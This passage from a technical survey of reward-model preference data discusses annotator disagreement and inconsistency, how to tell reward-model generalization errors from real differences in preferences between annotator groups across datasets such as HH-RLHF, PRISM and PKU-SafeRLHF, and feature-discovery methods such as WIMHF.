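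A stable average preference doesn't imply a high ceiling on performance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, split its annotations into random halves and got nearly the same overall preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. The paper warns that this reliability doesn't set a ceiling on performance. A large enough crowd will reliably reproduce a 55–45 split, even though 45% of its votes go against the majority.

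### Excess disagreement between groups

Now suppose two groups have judged the same item, with a share s of source annotators and a share t of target annotators picking the refusal. One person from each group disagree with probability

s(1 − t) + t(1 − s) = s + t − 2st

Two people from the same group disagree with probability 2s(1 − s) or 2t(1 − t), and the mean of these is

s(1 − s) + t(1 − t) = s + t − s² − t²

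Subtracting the average disagreement within groups from the disagreement between them leaves (s − t)², the excess disagreement. Averaged over items, this is the mean squared difference between the groups' choice probabilities.

If 60% of source annotators and 20% of target annotators would pick the refusal in the mailbox example, members of different groups disagree 56% of the time. Members of the same group disagree 40% of the time on average, so the excess is 16 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between the groups' refusal rates. If both groups split 50–50, any two annotators disagree half the time, whether or not they are in the same group, and the excess is zero.

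Because the differences are squared, a small result can reflect large differences. An excess of 4% could mean a 20-point difference on every item, or a 63-point difference on a tenth of the items and none on the rest.

Calculating how much of the disagreement is noise requires at least two votes per item from each group. HH-RLHF and LMArena have only one vote per item, so neither dataset shows how much its own annotators disagree.

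The formula also assumes that annotators choose independently, given the item and their group. Suppose the members of each group discuss every item and vote unanimously, and each group is equally likely to settle on either response. Then nobody disagrees within a group, but the groups disagree half the time. The excess is 50%, even though the two groups have the same tendencies. Annotators who confer or copy each other can produce a milder version of this error.

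*Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) offers a related measure for two sets of annotators who judged the same items. Like excess disagreement, it starts from pairs of annotators, one from each set. It divides their disagreement by the amount expected if their labels came from unrelated items, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 requires perfect agreement within each set as well as between them, so noise in either set lowers the score. A low score therefore has to be compared with the agreement within each set.

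### Inconsistency within a person

Disagreement inside a group has two sources. Its members may have different stable preferences, or each of them may give different answers on different days. Let q be the probability that one particular annotator picks A. That annotator contradicts their own earlier choice with probability 2q(1 − q), and across the group

disagreement between members = average disagreement with oneself + 2 × variance of q

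The last term is the stable part. Asking everyone twice can therefore separate two kinds of 73–27 split that look the same under the Bradley–Terry formula. If everyone leans mildly toward the refusal, they contradict themselves 39% of the time, just as often as they contradict each other, whereas if everyone is certain of their choice, they never contradict themselves.

Few preference datasets have the same person label the same comparison twice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compares three datasets for training personalized reward models, and its entry for consistency is a question mark for the only one with human labels. The paper points out that how consistently people repeat their own judgments limits how much personalization can help.

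In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those called slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. With so few people, the overall rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, the paper's reward model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, and if people repeat those preferences only about 74% of the time, more than half of the model's error may be noise.

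How stable an annotator's ratings are depends on the question, though. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, at 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect. The annotators seem to have had steady but different standards, although staying within one point is a lenient test of steadiness.

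### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people contradict themselves. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Non-attitudes are common in surveys, where many people stop giving opinions once "I don't know" is an option. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In classic experiments, people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option a higher numerical rating.

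Constructed preferences still contain information, whereas non-attitudes give a model nothing to learn. If someone picks the refusal in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. A person who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way will pass all four.

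Ghafouri and colleagues tried versions of the first two checks on two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for very similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

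| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Typical annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates depend heavily on which pairs one counts. In a wider search of PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of pairs were classed as inconsistent, nearly three times the share in the table. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, and the person may have liked one better.

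The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better test, and in those, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

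Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello," scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
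| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 25 non-attitudes don't mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers didn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. The sorting also depended partly on content. A large difference on a greeting counted as a non-attitude because the researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain it.

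Some of the 44 may not be retests. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, as Kirk and colleagues describe, participants rated two responses from the same model together. If the model wrote the same short reply twice, a person could have given identical texts different scores. That would be odd, but it wouldn't show that the person's opinion changed over time.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

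Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. To measure consistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from random sets of that person's scores, so a lower ratio means more consistent scoring. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above the median.

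That percentage appears to combine two comparisons. Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, which brings the total to 28, or about 18.7%. PluriHarms also has unusually many borderline prompts, so the share would probably be smaller in ordinary data.

The ratio also probably doesn't measure noise. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will have scores that vary a lot within a theme, while one who rates everything in it near 100 will look consistent. Removing the first rater could make the verdicts stricter without making them more reliable. Filtering this way before comparing two datasets might remove the value disagreement an investigator is looking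 for.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their broader argument, the most serious being that richer noise models could handle all of this. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents such a model, which uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. Ghafouri and colleagues' main reply, that different failures need different remedies, still seems convincing. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans toward permissive ratings and so won't average out, but this claim depends on the doubtful ratio.

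Annotator carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. But carelessness could easily explain a reply to "Hello" that scores both 10 and 100.

They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. Finding out need not cost much. In their example, repeating 5% of a project's 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items between the original and its repeat. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but an individual's estimated consistency could still be off by 20 points. Pooling all 500 repeats would estimate the dataset's average consistency to within about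 4 points.

### Telling mistakes from different interpretations

Repeating an item shows whether someone's answer changed, but not whether they now consider the first answer a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators directly in *VARIERR NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

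One item paired the statement that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the claim neither followed from the statement nor contradicted it, and they stood by this later. A third called it a contradiction but then rejected their own explanation. Two of the other three annotators accepted that explanation, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the label even though the annotator who chose it had abandoned it.

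Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Removing the labels they rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Requiring approval from at least two of the other three annotators instead raised it to 0.69. A substantial part of the disagreement therefore came from mistakes, but items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average after annotators checked their own work. Annotators also read their colleagues' arguments, so some may have changed their minds because they were persuaded, not because they had made a mistake. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) later found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning usually gave the same label, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how people reason.

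Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to test a more general model of labeling. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label. The other terms represent three sources of variation: the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's lasting habits (ρ), such as strictness, and passing influences (σ), such as fatigue. A logistic formula turns the total into a probability, much as Bradley–Terry does with score gaps. If people can reasonably read the same item differently, μ_j becomes μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a fourth source of variation, annotator i's own stable interpretation of the item.

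Whether a label counts as an error depends on the standard it is compared with. When Chew and colleagues measured errors against the consensus label, errors varied most across items (standard deviation 0.74) and less across annotators (0.30) and occasions (0.22). When they used each annotator's own later judgment instead, errors varied greatly across annotators (1.19) and hardly at all across items (0.05). Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error when measured against the consensus but lower odds when measured against the annotator's later judgment, so annotators tended to keep labels that others disagreed with.

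Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose labels to find out which standard suits a task. Acceptance should depend mainly on the item if there is one shared truth. If the truth differs from person to person, acceptance should depend more on the people involved, and certain pairs should regularly accept each other's reasoning. In VariErr, the variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for particular pairs of people and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label.

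Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better, but the evidence seems mixed. Items mattered about four times as much as pairs. The largest figure was for the person judging, but it may only mean that some people say "makes sense" more readily than others. In four of the 16 pairs, someone judged their own labels, which could account for part of the pair effect. The researchers also note that two people may agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut. These estimates come from only four annotators, doing a task that has more of a right answer than most preference judgments. Running the same test on preference data would require many more annotators, each of whom would have to explain their choices and judge other people's explanations.

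## Whether the model has generalized badly

If a preference model contradicts more of the target dataset's labels than noise can explain, the next thing to check is whether the model has generalized badly. Investigators usually start by training one model on each of several datasets and testing every model on all of them. The model trained on a dataset tends to predict that dataset's labels best. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports this for most of its comparisons among the HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork datasets. Some researchers take such results as evidence that preferences conflict, and others as evidence that models transfer poorly.

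### Two readings of the same pattern

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) reported an early grid of accuracies across training and test datasets in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, separately on five sources: the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, two OpenAI datasets (one comparing summaries, the other comparing answers researched on the web), and OASST1, from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Each model reached 62–69% accuracy on its own source, but training on one source sometimes lowered accuracy on the others below the untrained model's. The researchers concluded that the datasets differ in their preferences and even contain "preference conflicts."

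The untrained model scored 48–52%, about what guessing would give, so a score clearly below that range would suggest a reversed rule, as it did between the two halves of HH-RLHF. Small drops are weak evidence because the web-answer test set has only 901 items, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

The conflict looks less severe in the same study's results for a larger model. When Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on all five sources together, its accuracy on summaries was 57.5%, compared with 62.6% when they trained it on summaries alone. With Llama 2 7B, pooling the sources raised accuracy on summaries from 68.7% to 69.3% and also improved accuracy on two of the other four sources. Both models learned from the same labels, so part of the smaller model's drop in accuracy probably came from its limited capacity. The larger model may also have been better at recognizing which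 dataset an item came from and applying that dataset's rule.

Le and colleagues, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, interpret similar drops as failed transfer. Their main subject is weak-to-strong training, the setup mentioned earlier in which a larger student model learns from a smaller teacher. For comparison, they also trained the larger models directly on each dataset's own labels, which they call gold labels. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Two of the latter are new here: PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer responses with less safe ones, and RAIL, which uses several criteria for responsible AI. With gold labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

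| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic helpfulness | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic harmlessness | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
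| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The researchers repeated this with Qwen3-8B. Across both models and all 24 combinations of different source and target datasets, a model trained on another dataset's gold labels scored 5.2 points lower on average than one trained on the target's. The average gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the overall gap was 6.4 points, so most of it was present even with gold labels.

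Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal features toward patterns specific to one dataset. But they acknowledge the problem noted earlier, that prompts, response styles and labeling methods all differ between their datasets. Prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data.

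### Why the grid supports neither reading

Training on gold labels shows that machine-made labels aren't the main problem, but it doesn't distinguish bad generalization from different preferences. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.7 points lower on Anthropic's helpfulness labels than the model trained on Anthropic's data. That could be because the two groups of annotators choose differently, or because they would choose alike but the HelpSteer3 model handles short, casual conversations badly. Anthropic's data contains both the kind of conversation being tested and choices by the same group of annotators, so the advantage of training on it could come from either.

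The PKU-SafeRLHF results give reason to suspect that, in at least some cases, the model has generalized badly. Both models trained on other datasets predict PKU-SafeRLHF's labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF does. The RAIL model gets 96.5% of them right, 7 points more than the PKU-SafeRLHF model, though it was trained on less than a third as many pairs. The PKU-SafeRLHF model gets only 81.2% of RAIL's labels right. This looks more like a failure to generalize than a wide conflict between the two sets of labels, because such a conflict would make the RAIL model unlikely to match so many of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels. However, the two tests use different items, so a conflict could be concentrated in RAIL's.

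Two datasets from the same people, with the same preferences, can produce models that disagree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice probabilities, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. The weights matter when no set of scores fits all the probabilities. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model trained mostly on comparisons of A with B and B with C will rank A above B above C. A model trained mostly on comparisons of B with C and C with A will rank B above C above A, so the two models disagree about A and B.

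### Testing on new annotators

A more informative test changes the people and keeps the rest of the labeling project the same. OpenAI ran such a test for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and reported it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. The model predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of new annotators with 69.6%. (An appendix swaps these figures, apparently by mistake.) Most of what the model had learned therefore applied to the wider pool of annotators.

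A large drop on new annotators would show that a model had learned individual habits, or that people within the source pool disagree a lot. A small drop shows only that the model generalizes to people recruited and instructed in the same way, judging the same kinds of items. It may still rely on a shortcut that works for the whole pool. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same contractors who trained it. Success would show that the model fitted the contractors' judgments, which might not capture what the developers wanted.

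In a newer test, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) divided PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment by person, so that nobody's choices appeared in both training and test data. After one pass through the training data, test accuracy was about 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three passes it fell to 63% and 69%, so the extra training made the models worse at predicting the choices of unfamiliar people.

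In both datasets, most people wrote their own prompts, so leaving a person out of training also leaves out their prompts. A low score on that person could then come from the unfamiliar person or the unfamiliar items. If several people judge each item, the model can be tested separately on new people with familiar items and on familiar people with new items. Poor results only on new items would point to generalization error, unless those items are noisier.

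### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues built their experiment to find out which choices a model can predict from general patterns and which it has to memorize. For each dataset, they trained the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, 25 times on different subsets. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the training sets and was missing from the other 5. Its counterfactual memorization is

average P(correct | pair in training) − average P(correct | pair not in training)

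If the models give the preferred response a 95% chance of winning after training on the pair and a 35% chance without training on it, the score is 0.60. The models can reproduce the person's choice after training on it, but would otherwise have predicted the opposite.

The researchers then used language models and other tools to annotate each response for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal. A small neural network predicted memorization from the differences between responses, along with information from the datasets. It explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

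One of the strongest predictors in PRISM was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward model wasn't given the chatbots' names, but their styles differ enough to identify them. It learned to favor the styles of popular chatbots and memorized cases in which someone had preferred a less popular one. This shortcut works within PRISM because participants tended to prefer the popular chatbots. It may fail on a dataset with different chatbots, or on one where a popular chatbot gave a bad answer. In Community Alignment, where one chatbot wrote all the responses, the models memorized choices from one recruitment wave instead.

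Length and compliance followed a similar pattern. On unfamiliar pairs, the models tended to favor longer, more complex responses and responses that did what the user asked. They had to memorize cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Among the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs, the preferred response was often brief and sometimes a single word. The models had overgeneralized, applying a tendency in the training data more strongly to new items than to the items they had trained on.

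The models also memorized many pairs on which people had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since such pairs should be easy to predict from general rules. For PRISM, the training formula explicitly favored larger score gaps on those pairs, which partly explains the result. But the result also appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula didn't favor larger gaps.

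Another group of PRISM pairs looks more like real disagreement. The models were only moderately accurate on these pairs whether or not they had trained on them, and many of the responses took sides on controversial political topics. Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively attribute the moderate accuracy to users who prefer different answers. If so, the method could help an investigator separate the two types of error, because models can predict a shortcut's exceptions only after training on them, while pairs that people disagree about stay hard to predict even after training. However, random noise can also look like an exception, because a model can memorize a misclick.

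Each pair was missing from only five training sets, so its score is imprecise. The analysis found associations between features and memorization, but it did not test whether changing a feature changes memorization. A smaller set of runs with a model three times as large gave similar results for PRISM, but reward models in commercial use are often much larger.

### How a shortcut can pass for a value

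Suppose 60% of PRISM's participants would prefer the refusal in the mailbox example. A model trained on their choices has learned that people usually prefer compliance, and it has memorized the exceptions it saw. The mailbox prompt is new, so the model applies the general pattern and gives the refusal only a 20% chance. If 90% of HH-RLHF's workers would choose the refusal, the prediction differs from their choices by 70 points, which makes PRISM's participants appear to have a very different attitude to safety. But 40 of those points are the model's error in predicting its own annotators.

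An investigator can look for this error without any target labels by splitting the source's held-out items according to whether the suspected shortcut gives the right answer, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups. A hypothetical model might be right on 85% of pairs when the preferred response is longer and on 53% when it is shorter. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is longer in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 34% of RAIL's, so the model would score 72% on the first dataset and 64% on the second. Accuracy would fall by 8 points even if the model handled each kind of pair equally well in both datasets.

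That test can mislead if the source annotators really do like longer answers. The pairs in which a shorter answer won would then include more misclicks and close calls, and any model would do worse on them. Having those pairs labeled several times would show how much of the shortfall comes from noisy labels.

Rewriting responses is a more direct test. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAssistant reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other datasets, and found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the model more likely to contradict the human labels. If changing only the tone reverses the model's preference, the model is relying on tone. But people may care about tone too, so the test also requires showing them the rewritten responses. If their choices change along with the model's, the model has learned a preference they share.

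Shortcuts and noise can also produce a high error rate within a single dataset. The reward model that Revel and colleagues tested contradicted 26% of the HH-RLHF labels it had trained on. The annotators, instructions and items were the same, so a difference between source and target couldn't have caused the disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with many of the same labels, which suggests that some were mistakes or close calls, or that the two models shared a reading of "helpful" and "harmless" that differed from the annotators'.

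### More data, larger models and regularization

If a model fails because it has learned too little, more source data should improve its performance on the target, even without target labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of LMArena votes. Larger training sets improved accuracy on each dataset's own test items, but the gains were often small. The largest, for PKU-SafeRLHF, were 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, more data often made no difference and sometimes hurt performance. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

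If adding source data improved performance on the target, that would be evidence of model error, because the extra data contains no information about what the target's annotators prefer. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the annotators may differ or the extra data may have reinforced a shortcut that works throughout the source dataset. Noisy source labels are a less likely explanation. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, models based on Llama 2 7B kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, although their predictions became less confident.

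It is similarly unclear whether larger models learn a better general rule, as Llama 2 7B may have done on the pooled data, or learn to recognize each dataset. Testing them on a dataset they haven't trained on rules out the second possibility, unless their earlier training included something similar.

Regularization limits how far training can change a model. Le and colleagues propose a form of it called representation anchoring. They suspect that a pretrained language model already has features useful for judging responses, and that training on one preference dataset distorts them. So they keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

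total loss = preference loss + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' internal features for the response, measured at the last layer. A large λ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to fit the labels. The researchers chose λ = 0.0001 using HelpSteer3 alone. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with HelpSteer3 as the source:

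| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Weak-to-strong with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| SEAM, another weak-to-strong method | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Gold HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic's labels by 6.7 points without using any of them, and it improved accuracy on HelpSteer3 as well. Those 6.7 points of the original shortfall therefore came from how the model was trained. Simpler restraints, such as stopping training early, recovered some of them too. On Anthropic's data, the anchored model did about as well as the model trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels, but it was still 11.5 points behind one trained on Anthropic's labels. The remaining gap could come from different preferences or from errors that anchoring doesn't fix.

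The SEAM results show how this test can mislead. SEAM matched Anthropic's labels best, but its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 17 points lower than with ordinary training. It may have done well on the target partly because it learned less about what HelpSteer3's annotators wanted. Target accuracy is therefore good evidence of better generalization only if source accuracy doesn't drop. Anchoring doesn't always help. The student mentioned earlier that fell behind its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data was an anchored Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training did better there, and trying other anchoring strengths and layers didn't solve the problem.

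### Adding a few target labels

Training on a small sample of target labels often closes much of the gap, but this doesn't show whether distribution shift or value disagreement caused the gap. The sample contains both the target's items and its annotators' choices, and either could account for the improvement. The improvement Cui and colleagues got by adding human-labeled data to UltraFeedback is ambiguous for the same reason.

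A control with different annotators can separate the two effects. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies such a control to individuals. It compares how well three scoring rules predict a person's held-out choices: one fitted to everyone, one to that person, and one to a randomly chosen other person. It measures the benefit of personalization as the advantage of the person's own rule over the other person's, because fitting a rule to a single individual can't by itself explain that advantage.

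One control for two datasets is to fine-tune one copy of the model on target annotators' labels and another on source annotators' labels for the same target items. If both copies improve equally on the target, the original model lacked training on that kind of item. If only the copy trained on target annotators' labels improves, the two groups probably choose differently, though their instructions could still be the cause. This control costs more than adding existing labels because source annotators have to judge target items.

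An easier check is whether accuracy on similar source items falls as accuracy on the target rises. Conflicting labels should make it fall, but it can also fall because the model forgets some of its earlier training. If accuracy rises on both, the original model had probably generalized badly, unless it has since learned to tell the two datasets apart and treat them differently.

One can also tell the model what the target's annotators want instead of giving it their labels. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models predicted individual users' preferences with 70–75% accuracy without any information about the user. An evaluator given the user's criteria reached 98–99%. The reward models evidently lacked information about what each user wanted, though the near-perfect score is less surprising because the benchmark's labels are based on those criteria. The paper attributes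 the 70–75% to overlap between personal criteria and general standards such as clarity. A model can therefore predict most of a group's choices without learning anything specific to that group.

### Looking where models disagree most

Random test items often tell an investigator little, because most reward models agree on them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the items on which two models disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then choose pairs of responses a₁ and a₂ that maximize

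| [s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)] |

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. The researchers compared ten reward models on responses to 1,000 prompts, choosing ten response pairs for each of the 45 possible pairings of models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 response pairs. The best reward model agreed with it 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. The worst one had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, so strong results on a fixed benchmark may not carry over to unusual items.

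These percentages are relative. When two models prefer opposite responses, one must agree with the judge and the other must disagree, so the average agreement rate is close to 50% however good the models are. An agreement rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong three-quarters of the time on ordinary items.

The rankings also depend on the judge's standards. Claude's instructions listed qualities such as accuracy, clarity and conciseness, so a reward model trained on the preferences of people with other priorities could lose even if it predicted those preferences perfectly. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three language technology researchers 94.5% of the time. This supports using Claude in place of those researchers, but the source annotators might have judged differently. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of Claude's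 judgments, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its safety score fell by 1.6 points.

The method is better at telling error from disagreement if the source annotators act as the judges. An investigator could train one model on each dataset, find the target items on which the two models differ most, and show those items to source annotators under the original instructions. If the annotators mostly agree with the source model, it has predicted their judgments correctly, and their labels differ from those in the target dataset. If they mostly agree with the target model, the source model has generalized badly. A few hundred judgments could be enough to show which problem is more common among those items, but estimating how common it is in the whole target dataset would require a random sample.

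## What each dataset rewards, compared feature by feature

If bad generalization doesn't explain all of a model's errors on the target dataset, the two groups of annotators may be rewarding different things. A list of the response features each group favors is more useful for finding those differences than an accuracy of 65%. The list might show that both groups favor concrete answers while only one favors jokes, so the investigator would know which items to look at.

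Researchers who choose the features in advance find only what they thought to look for. Movva and colleagues developed a method, WIMHF, that finds the features in the data instead. They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They first removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as math problems.

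### From pairs of responses to a list of features

WIMHF has three steps. The first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly. So WIMHF trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few learned features. Each dataset has its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of it, negative if B does, and zero if it doesn't apply.

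In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis." A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.

Only the third step uses the annotators' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

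Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic formula that Bradley–Terry also uses. The length term matters because people often prefer longer answers, and without it any feature common in long answers, such as headings, would get credit for their length. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B does. A change of −30 points means that, at equal length, the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other one 65%.

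Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict annotators' choices. The features averaged an AUC of 0.672 on five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the list of features for HH-RLHF is missing much of what its annotators reward.

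The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. In 60% of cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. A match only required the same topic, so an explanation that praised a list would match a feature for avoiding lists. Three outside machine learning researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed interpretable and 41 helpful.

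An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to propose the features. Given one pair and the annotator's choice, the model suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." The researchers group similar principles, keep one from each group, and have the model apply each one to the whole dataset. The principles that best reproduce the annotators' choices form a "constitution." When the researchers reversed the labels of a human-annotated dataset, a language model following the resulting constitution matched 61% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 34% for a model without one.

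Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF and from an older method on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the older method's 50. The older method's features were more general, and none of them revealed that LMArena users favor unsafe answers. But 21 of them remained significant in a regression that included both sets, so it seems worth running both methods.

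### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps of WIMHF find the ways in which the paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. These are the only preferences the labels could record. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the labels.

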